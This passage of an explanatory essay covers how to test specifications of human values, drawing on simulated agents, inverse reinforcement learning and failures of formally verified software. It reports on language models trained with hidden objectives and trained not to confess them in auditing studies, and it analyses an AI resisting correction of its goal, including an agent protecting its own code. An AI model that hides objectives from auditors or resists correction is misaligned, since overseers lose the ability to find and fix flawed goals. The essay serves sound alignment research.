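Besides using proofs, researchers can look for faults in a specification that nobody can run by testing a reduced version on a simple simulated agent whose values they know. They choose the agent's values, beliefs and flaws, hide them from the procedure that extracts values, and compare its output with what they chose. This test suits MetaEthical.AI and PreDCA, which are designed to find the values an agent already has. It suits Christiano's proposal and QACI less well, because both depend on a person writing something down.

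### Ku's automated tests

Ku reported that about 42 per cent of the procedures in MetaEthical.AI had an automated test, which runs a procedure on a small input and compares the output with the one she expected. The tests mostly covered the easier procedures, on simple cases. She thought a sympathetic programmer could have worked out what she meant despite most of the bugs the tests found. She expected the untested procedures to contain many more bugs, but thought these would be fairly minor too.

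Ku remarked that code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on existing machines. She thought a testing framework with stubs, which return fixed answers in place of slow procedures, might help considerably. For example, a stub could supply Ana's decision algorithm so that a test could check the later steps without first searching for the algorithm.

Tests like these check whether a procedure does what its author intended. If the theory behind the procedures is mistaken, every procedure could pass and the program could still return the wrong values for Ana. Finding such an error requires running all the steps together on an agent whose values are known independently of the theory's output. Ku does not appear to have published such a test.

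### A version small enough to run

Ana's simplified brain has three clusters of neurons, and C fires one moment after A and B fire together. Suppose a researcher designs this as an agent that wants x, believes that act y would bring about x, and decides to do y when it has both that desire and that belief. The desire, belief and decision can each be present or absent, which gives eight decision states, and the clusters have eight firing patterns. The extraction procedure receives only a table of which firing pattern follows which.

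There are 8^8, or about 17 million, ways to translate the patterns into decision states, and a laptop can try them all. As a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, the laptop can run all of the roughly two million programs of up to 20 bits in some small language, for 1,000 steps each, and record the length of the shortest one that prints a given object. If no program prints the object, its complexity is taken to be its own full length.

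Ku's commuting condition would not narrow the search much, because all 40,320 translations that relabel the firing patterns one for one satisfy it, including one that swaps belief and desire. The test would therefore show whether the other criteria, such as compression and coherence, select the reading the researcher started with.

A fourth cluster, for Ana's wish to be rid of her craving, would double both the patterns and the decision states to 16. That would allow 16^16 translations, about 1.8 × 10^19, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Exhaustive search is therefore impractical even for the simplest agent with a preference about its preferences, and MetaEthical.AI uses such preferences to determine what a person really values. A cleverer search could reject many of the translations early.

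### False beliefs and temptation

Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer what an agent wants from what it does, has a larger body of experiments. Its usual methods assume that the agent does what is best for its goals, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, challenge this assumption with a case much like Ana's, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

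They simulated agents that walk across a small map to find a place to eat. An agent may falsely believe, for example, that a closed noodle shop is open. It may also be impatient in an inconsistent way, dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. Suppose k is 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and a doughnut from a shop on the way is worth 6.

| Position | Doughnut | Café meal | Preferred |
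|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the shop and 5 from the café | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/6 = 1.67 | Café |
| Near the shop, 1 step from it and 3 from the café | 6/2 = 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 | Doughnut |

A "naive" agent does not foresee this change, so it sets out for the café and ends up with a doughnut. A "sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

To infer an agent's preferences, Evans and colleagues calculated how probable the observed walks were under different combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness. In one case the agent ended up with doughnuts on the first and third of three walks, and took the long way round to the café on the second. The calculation gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. Using a model without inconsistent impatience, they inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the trip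 to the café as random noise.

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgment instead of hidden values. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. The agreement shows that the procedure's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but the people were almost evenly divided, so their judgments are a poor standard for whether an inference is correct. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard as a priority for later work.

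### Learning the flaws as well as the values

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which flaws an agent could have. Learning the flaws from behaviour too would be more convenient, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's values and its way of planning. Any values are compatible with the observed behaviour if the agent's planning ignores them and simply produces that behaviour. Choosing the simplest combination of values and planning does not solve the problem either.

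The most worrying alternative reverses the agent's values. An agent that walks straight to its food might want food and plan well, or it might want to starve and plan as badly as possible. Ku's program examines the brain as well as the behaviour, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the same brain could fit both interpretations, and the program's criterion of instrumental rationality would have to exclude the second.

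Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much one has to assume, using twelve kinds of simulated agent. Some planned perfectly, and others were inconsistently impatient, short-sighted, or overconfident or underconfident about the effects of their moves. Half of the twelve also chose with some randomness. The agents moved around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty.

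Each method had to infer the value of every square from 8,000 examples. Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly with the inferred values and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned. They also measured how often each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls in the grid changed. The table gives the results for two of the agents.

| Method | Reward earned, perfect planner | Reward earned, planner with random choices | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
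|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |
| Neural network that learns the agent's planning from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Neural network that starts by assuming perfect planning, then adapts | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| Neural network with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network with no starting assumption predicted moves best but recovered almost nothing of what the agent wanted. For the perfect planner, the exact calculation recovered values well but predicted moves badly, partly because several moves are often equally good. Anyone choosing among these methods by how well they predict behaviour would have picked the worst one for identifying values.

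Averaged over all twelve agents, the two networks that learned the agent's planning with some help earned 89.5 and 86.4 per cent of the reward. A network that assumed perfect planning throughout earned 67.0 per cent, and one that assumed random slips earned 79.7. Learning the agents' flaws therefore helped, provided that the network either began by assuming that agents are roughly competent or saw some tasks where the values were given. Shah and colleagues also assumed that an agent plans the same way in all similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people may have different habits for different tasks.

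An agent's flaws can also make its values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with one reward above it and another below. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which it prefers. An optimistic agent goes for the larger reward despite the risk, which shows the observer its preference.

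### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that it can cause a large one. They measured the distance between two sets of values on a scale from 0, where both rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite.

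One of their theorems concerns the discount factor, which determines how much less an agent cares about a reward when it comes one step later. If an extractor uses a factor that differs even slightly from the agent's own, the usual models of behaviour cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

Here is how that can happen. An agent discounts by 0.90 per day, and prefers a cake worth 5 to a walk worth 1. An extractor assumes 0.91. It can explain the agent's choices by supposing that the walk brings 9,101 points today and costs 10,000 tomorrow, because

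$$9{,}101-0.91\times 10{,}000=1.$$

At the agent's real rate, however, this walk is worth 9,101 − 9,000, or 101. An AI that adopted the inferred values and later corrected the discount factor would choose the walk over the cake, so the correction would make its choices worse.

The same limit applies if the extractor is slightly wrong about the effects of an agent's actions. A third theorem covers small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose one agent chooses tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time, and another chooses coffee over tea 50.1 per cent of the time. If both are slightly more likely to choose the option they prefer, they have opposite preferences, but an observer would need about a million choices to tell them apart reliably. These agents might hardly care which drink they get, but an agent that cared a great deal and chose very erratically would behave in the same way.

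Some errors are harmless, such as being wrong about how randomly an agent chooses. An extractor that makes this error misjudges the strength of all the agent's preferences by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Skalse and Abate also suggest that restricting which values an extractor may consider could avoid some of the bad cases, as long as the agent's true values remain in the set. In the example, this might mean excluding enormous gains and losses that almost cancel. A penalty for complexity might have a similar effect, since large numbers take extra bits to write down, but nobody has proved that the penalties in MetaEthical.AI or PreDCA are enough.

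### Means that look like ends

An extractor should also be able to report that there is no goal to find. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, and a utility function U, the measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D)-\log\tfrac1n\right],$$

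where D is the agent's choice, the average E is over what the agent actually does, and π_β(D) is the probability of that choice for an agent that pursues U with a degree of reliability β.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells cheese on its left or its right. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a goal of obtaining cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly once β is negative. They mention that one could attach a minus sign to such cases.

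One experiment, on a grid beside a cliff, varied how many squares counted as the agent's goal, from one to four. With more goal squares, the agent's success became weaker evidence that it was pursuing that goal. But the score stayed high for whichever goal best explained the agent's behaviour, because the agent always walked to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those. This is awkward for value extraction, because the agent was equally happy with any of the goal squares, but an AI that adopted the best-fitting goal would steer it towards a few of them.

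They also proved that behaviour can appear at least as strongly directed at a means as at the end it serves. This happens, for example, when someone saves money only to buy medicine and their decisions can affect the medicine only through the money. For the same reason, it might be hard to tell whether Ana values her health or the money she spends on it, until a powerful AI offered her one without the other.

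The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. If these include the agent's actions, any agent without randomness looks perfectly directed at taking exactly the actions it takes, much as the tea-drinker in the PreDCA example could have wanted to make exactly those ten choices. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions from the outcomes, whereas PreDCA penalizes complex goals. If the measured outcomes omit what the agent cares about, its score could be misleadingly low.

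### Objectives planted in language models

The simulated agents above are tiny, and their designers understand every part of them. Language models are closer to brains in that nobody designed their internal workings by hand. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and then ask others to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues, three of four teams detected the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in its reward.

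*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of exercise into a repeatable test with 56 models. The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and trained each copy to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or resistance to AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to its behaviour.

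An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the most useful additional tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

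The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. The same tool found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing. In models trained on conversations with the stronger training, the average over all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the models with the easiest training, but slightly lowered it for those with the stronger training against confessing. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one such tool revealed patterns related to the format of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

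These results show how hard it is to find the right hypothesis in a mass of internal detail, which Ku's program would do by trying every hypothesis. They count more against the hope of easily approximating the specification than against the specification itself. A value extractor also has a harder task than the investigating agent, because it must return one complete utility function, while the agent gets ten guesses at a single habit.

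The planted behaviours may be easier to find than values that develop gradually, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one in directly, and such narrow training can leave recognizable traces. The answer key is also incomplete because it omits behaviours Llama already had. An investigator who correctly reported one of these would get no credit.

### Agents without a hidden answer

In the grids that Shah and colleagues used, an agent's values are numbers attached to squares, and the extractor returns numbers for the same squares, so it never has to work out whether an internal symbol means "square". MetaEthical.AI would have to establish that Ana's x means cigarettes rather than their smell, so a fair test would hide the agent's vocabulary as well as its values. One group could build the agents however it liked, and another could apply the extractor without knowing how the agents worked.

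For some agent designs, there is no agreed answer to what the agent values. In his discussion with Kosoy, Christiano described simple models of a person who isn't pursuing any fixed set of preferences, even imperfectly. The person might consist of several processes with different goals, or have preferences that depend on the available options. The person's preferences about their own preferences might also conflict, and develop differently depending on the order in which the person reflects on them.

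A programmer could easily build an agent with two processes that take turns controlling it, one that wants tea and one that wants coffee. One extractor might give both drinks equal weight, while another might give more weight to the drink wanted by whichever process is in control for longer. The programmer knows everything about this agent but still cannot say either answer is wrong without first deciding what such an agent values. If people are like this, tests on agents with a single utility function would miss the hardest part of the problem.

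Kosoy replied that people regard some of their own choices as mistakes, which makes sense only if they were trying to achieve something. That is a good reason to think an extractor has something to find. But a person can regret a choice without having a complete ranking of possible outcomes, so it does not follow that every conflict has an answer.

Another difficulty is that, with only 17 million possible translations, the right reading of Ana's three clusters may win just because no wrong one happens to score better. A real brain allows vastly more translations, so a wrong one has many more chances to win. But the right reading's lead might also grow with the size of the brain, as Kosoy's expectation that reasonable choices agree would suggest. Running the test on agents with three, four and five clusters, using a search that rejects bad translations early, would give some evidence about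 which effect is stronger.

### When a simple test is strong evidence

Another participant in the same discussion doubted that anyone could develop a value extractor safely, because nobody gets feedback when it is wrong. An incorrect list of someone's values may look fine until an AI acts on it, whereas a forecast of what they will do tomorrow can fail visibly. Kosoy agreed that testing is very hard, but argued that tests on simple cases are much stronger evidence when there are principled reasons to believe a specification is right than when it was assembled from methods that merely seem to work.

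Geometry shows why this could be true. A surveyor who has a proof of Pythagoras's theorem might measure three triangles to check that she has understood it. Another surveyor adjusts a formula with ten constants until it fits ten triangles. The formula has passed more tests than the theorem, but because it was adjusted to fit those ten triangles, it would have passed whether or not it works for an eleventh.

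MetaEthical.AI is between the two. Philosophical theories determine its structure, but it also contains weights, and in the earlier example its interpretation of Ana's brain changed when the weight on charity passed 1.71. If Ku chose a weight of 2 because it gave the right answer for a simulated Ana, that answer would not be evidence for the program, but right answers for new agents at the same weight would be. If critics rejected the theories, the principled reasons would be in dispute, and Ku would have less of the advantage that Kosoy describes.

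Kosoy suggested another test, in which a superintelligent system that only answers mathematical questions would use the extracted utility function to compare exactly described situations. People could then check whether the function ranked a happy village above an empty one. She acknowledged that this would work only for fairly simple situations. A utility function could pass and still give a high rank to a complicated outcome that would horrify everyone.

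### Results that would refute a specification

One clear failure is enough to show that a specification meant to find any agent's values is wrong. For example, the small version of MetaEthical.AI might infer that the simulated Ana hates cigarettes but is very bad at avoiding them. It might also return different values when a researcher reorders the clusters or adds a fourth, unconnected one, even though neither change affects what she wants.

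A defender of the specification would first argue that the small version uses a poor substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. A researcher can check this by raising the limit on program length from 12 bits to 16 and then 20. If the wrong reading loses its lead, the substitute was probably at fault, but if its lead grows, the specification itself may be at fault. Large systems rarely allow this check because their approximations are too far from the exact definition for anyone to tell which caused an error.

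Ku could also answer that she wrote the program for adult human brains, and that three clusters of neurons are not a brain. This would be reasonable if she could name the feature the small agent lacks and predict that adding it would correct the result. If she could name it only after each failure, no test on a simulated agent could count against the program, so none could count in its favour either.

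## Specification errors in formally verified systems

Programmers have been proving for decades that ordinary software conforms to its specifications, and others have looked for mistakes in the results. Their findings give some idea of how much could still go wrong even if critics stopped finding faults in a specification of values and engineers then proved that a particular AI conforms to it.

### What a correctness proof states

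A proof of correctness concerns a program P, a specification S and a set of assumptions A about the hardware, the compiler and the environment. It establishes that

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every run of } P \text{ satisfies } S.$$

Suppose P has to sort names, and S requires it to return a list in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets S, because an empty list is in order. The programmer can repair S by also requiring the output to contain the same names as the input. A proof that P meets the repaired S covers every possible input list, whereas a tester can try only some of them. But P can still fail if memory is faulty or the compiler mistranslates the program, because the assumptions in A exclude those faults.

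### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that stops other programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 its developers reported a machine-checked proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines in all, meets an abstract specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong.

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines (on ARM processors) are correct |
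| Boot code | About 1,200 lines put the kernel into the right initial state |
| Hardware | It behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly |
| Devices that access memory directly | There are none, or they do not overwrite the kernel |
| The kernel's own use of virtual memory | The developers identified every condition that matters |
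| Leaks of secret information | The model includes every channel through which information can leak |

The developers know that the last assumption is false. Their proof covers the places where the kernel stores information, but not timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long the kernel takes to respond. The proof remains valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. A proof about MetaEthical.AI could have the same limitation. If the model of Ana's brain left out a hormone that affects her choices, the program could return a utility function that is correct for the model but wrong for Ana.

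Such a list is still very useful, because anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few specific claims instead of thousands of lines of code. The developers think false assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than mistakes in the proof. For some processors, an automatic tool also checks the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But seL4 users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers, and no list of assumptions would reveal that.

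### Random tests of a verified compiler

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers, and compared the outputs. If a program prints 7 with two compilers and 9 with a third, the third is probably wrong, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

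The CompCert compiler comes with a proof that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert compile programs incorrectly, in a part that the proof did not cover. In one case, the compiled program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1, and the test returned false.

Two other bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert tried to put −44,432 in an instruction that had room only for a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768. The model omitted this limit because the developers relied on the next tool in the chain to reject such numbers, which it did.

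Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. These stages rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert's main developer responded to their reports of bugs elsewhere in CompCert by extending the proof to more of the compiler. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no case in which it generated wrong code.

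This is strong evidence that proofs prevent the errors they cover. But the method compares compilers that all follow the same written standard for C. If the standard had been wrong, all the compilers would have produced the same wrong answer.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data consistent across several servers and came with machine-checked proofs.

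| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approves any program if the prover crashes |
| Specifications | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for errors in the protocols. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a single year for four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the reports concerned protocols. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

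One of the tool errors could have made a proof worthless. The IronFleet package contained a prover that could not start because its libraries were for a different type of processor. The verifier first output a message reporting no errors, then another reporting that the prover had failed. Another tool processed only the first message and built the program as if the proof had succeeded. It would have done the same for a program containing a false assertion.

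The most instructive case concerns repeated requests. If a customer's computer asks a bank to pay £100 and gets no reply, it may send the request again, and the bank should not pay twice. IronFleet's server contains code that recognizes repeats. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not require the code, but they did not consider that a bug. As they understood the property they had proved, it did not cover repeats, which the application could handle itself.

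The gap did no harm because the programmers knew what such a server is for and had written code to ignore repeated requests, even though the specification didn't require it. An AI that maximizes a utility function has no reason to preserve something the function leaves out. If ignoring repeated requests took a little time and the specification rewarded only speed, the AI would stop ignoring them. A specification error may therefore be more dangerous in an optimizing AI than in software that people write by hand.

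Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such gaps by disabling parts of a program at random and checking whether it still passes verification. The tool found the missing requirement after an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another. Critics could test a specification of values similarly by describing an AI that obviously misbehaves and trying to prove that it meets the specification. A proof would refute the specification, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence in its favour, because proofs about an uncomputable goal may be very hard to find.

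### An attack that a proof had missed

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network check each other's identity. Everyone has a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number. Bob sends her number back with a random number of his own, and she returns his. Only Bob could have read the first message and only Alice could have read the second, so each should be sure who the other is.

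*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed that the protocol fails if Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest user, Ivan. Ivan decrypts her number, encrypts it again for Bob and claims to be Alice. Bob encrypts his reply for Alice, so Ivan cannot read it, but he can forward it to her. Alice takes it for Ivan's answer, decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Ivan, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can tell it to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

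The repair is to include Bob's name in his reply. Alice expects to see Ivan's name there, so she rejects the forwarded message.

Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham had earlier "proven" the protocol correct in a logic designed for this purpose. Meadows writes in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that this logic assumes participants do not divulge secrets. Alice follows the protocol exactly, yet she divulges a secret when she sends Bob's number to Ivan. Lowe assumed instead that the intruder might be an ordinary user with whom honest people start conversations.

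In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe then used an automatic checker to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system. He also proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size. Meadows found a further attack on the original protocol by dropping another assumption, that participants can always tell a name from a random number.

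Each of these results depends on what the analyst assumes an intruder can do. QACI similarly assumes that the AI cannot calculate a particular hash. Its designers would have to guess the abilities of a system much more capable than they are, and that system might gain by calculating the hash.

### Specifications written by language models

Language models may soon write many formal specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 189 small programming tasks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks, a correct specification (neither too strict nor too loose) for 52.3 per cent, and a correct proof for 4.9 per cent.

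*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test with 161 tasks. For each task, a model had to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, write a program, and prove that the program met the hidden specification. The models of the time completed one task. Thakur and colleagues deliberately made their specifications "non-computable" so that a model could not copy one as its program. In CLEVER, this means only that Lean cannot evaluate the specification by running it. The functions it describes, such as the Fibonacci numbers, may be easy to compute.

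A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer systems on the same tasks. Over several attempts, each system wrote arguably valid specifications for between 87.0 and 98.8 per cent of the tasks. The systems themselves judged validity, and the researchers inspected the best system's judgments.

The hidden specifications, which people wrote, were much worse. Sosso and colleagues found 80 of the 161 arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. People had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it.

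In 48 of the 80, the writer had expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. A common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, someone who wants to require that an AI stop if a person objects might write "a person objects and the AI stops". To satisfy this, the AI would have to make sure that somebody always objects. The most common of the remaining errors was misreading the task, which occurred in 21 specifications.

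Another 13 tasks had a sound specification that none of the best system's versions matched, because the task's wording allowed more than one reasonable reading. The readings often differed on what a program should do with an input outside the expected range. Even when the system could offer up to four readings of a task, it matched few additional specifications.

A successful proof gave little protection against a wrong specification. The three systems proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications. The scoring rule also wrongly counted any two specifications that no program could meet as equivalent, which let one system pass two tasks. Other tests avoid the problem by not asking systems to write specifications. Sosso and colleagues note that *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), for example, supplies the specifications and tests only the steps that follow.

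Executable tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro score AI systems on real programming tasks by running tests on the code they write, and OpenAI's audits in 2026 found that many of those tests were faulty. For example, if a test requires a function to have a particular name that the task never mentioned, it will reject a correct program that uses a different name.

All these mistakes concern short programs whose purpose hardly anyone disputes. A specification of values is longer, and people disagree about what it should contain. Automatic checks could catch many of the slips in CLEVER, so its error rate probably overstates the danger for a carefully reviewed specification, though the misreadings would be harder to catch.

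### An old dispute about proofs of programs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that proofs of programs would never earn the trust that mathematicians place in theorems. Mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use the result in their own work. The three thought that proofs of programs would be too long and dull for anyone to do the same.

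Defenders of verification answer that a small program can check every step of a proof, however tedious. CompCert's record supports them on this, but less so on another point made by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. They argued that because people's requirements are informal, the step from a requirement to a formal specification must be informal too. No checker can perform that step, so a specification still needs critical human readers even when a program has checked the proof.

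The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. He argued that one can prove how an abstract machine will behave, but must observe a physical computer to learn how it behaves. Several computer scientists replied angrily that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise, and that a proof with stated assumptions is still valuable. seL4's developers acknowledge that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, but regard a short, explicit list of them as a large improvement. The two sides can still disagree about how often such assumptions fail, and studies like those of Yang and Fonseca help answer that question.

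### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, revived the dispute with a more ambitious proposal, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be probabilistic. For an AI that runs a power grid, it might be that the chance of a blackout in any year is below one in 10,000.

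Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone could build a good enough model. A proof that a new drug will harm nobody would need an accurate model of the human body, which biologists do not have. Without one, these critics argue, the guarantee applies only to the symbols in the model, much as Fetzer said of programs.

Supporters reply that the model need not be complete. It can include several rival theories and give each a probability, and the verifier can reject any action whose effects are too uncertain. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens while the AI is running, and hand control to a simpler system if they diverge. This is a good answer for the power grid, where the specification might cover only voltage, frequency and a few other measurable quantities. It is less convincing for a drug that might do harm decades later, because the comparison would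 come too late.

Monitoring also protects against errors in the model much better than against errors in the specification. If the model wrongly predicts the voltage, a meter will show it. If the specification omits that hospitals need power first, every prediction may come true while patients die. People would notice the deaths, but the automatic comparison of predictions with measurements would not detect a fault. Supporters can limit this risk by specifying only a few dangers to avoid and leaving other decisions to people. Ku, Christiano and Leake want to define what a powerful AI should pursue in general, so they cannot keep their specifications this narrow.

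### Use, testing and revision

Verified software has improved largely because people kept finding its mistakes. CompCert's developer extended the proof after outsiders reported bugs, and corrections to CLEVER's specifications are under way for the next release. Nobody published the attack on Needham and Schroeder's protocol for 17 years, but the repair only required adding one name to one message.

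Users and testers find mistakes by comparing what a program does with what it should do. Yang and colleagues could compare against other compilers, and a bank's customers can compare against their own records. Nobody could compare the output of MetaEthical.AI with the right utility function for Ana. People could watch an AI that has this output as its goal, and might notice at once if it did something horrible, but a bad goal can look good while the AI is weak.

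Review in advance would therefore have to find nearly every serious error. Suppose a specification has 100 clauses, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error after review. The chance that the whole specification has none is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If better review cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, the chance would rise to about 90 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since reviewers who share a philosophical theory will tend to miss the same ones.

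Revision is also difficult because an AI, unlike a compiler, may resist it. An AI that maximizes a utility function will usually expect to score worse by its current function if someone replaces that function. In the model by Ring and Orseau described earlier, the best reward-maximizing agent used its actions to protect its own code. If an AI with a faulty goal were powerful enough to prevent changes, its developers might never be able to correct the specification.

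Designers could try to build error correction into the goal. In Christiano's 2012 definition, Mei can spend as long as she likes looking for mistakes in her answer before she submits it. This may remove errors in her first ideas about ethics, but it cannot fix an error in the definition of Mei. If the simplest program that fits the recordings is not a model of her, her reflection never takes place.

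Developers could also install the goal first in an AI that cannot prevent people from switching it off, and replace the goal if something looks wrong. This would restore much of what makes ordinary software reliable. But while people were still looking for errors in the specification, they would be relying on the AI's limits or on some separate reason for it to accept correction. A proof that the AI pursues its specified goal would then need a second proof that it lets people change that goal. These two properties conflict unless the specification itself gives the AI a reason to accept the change.
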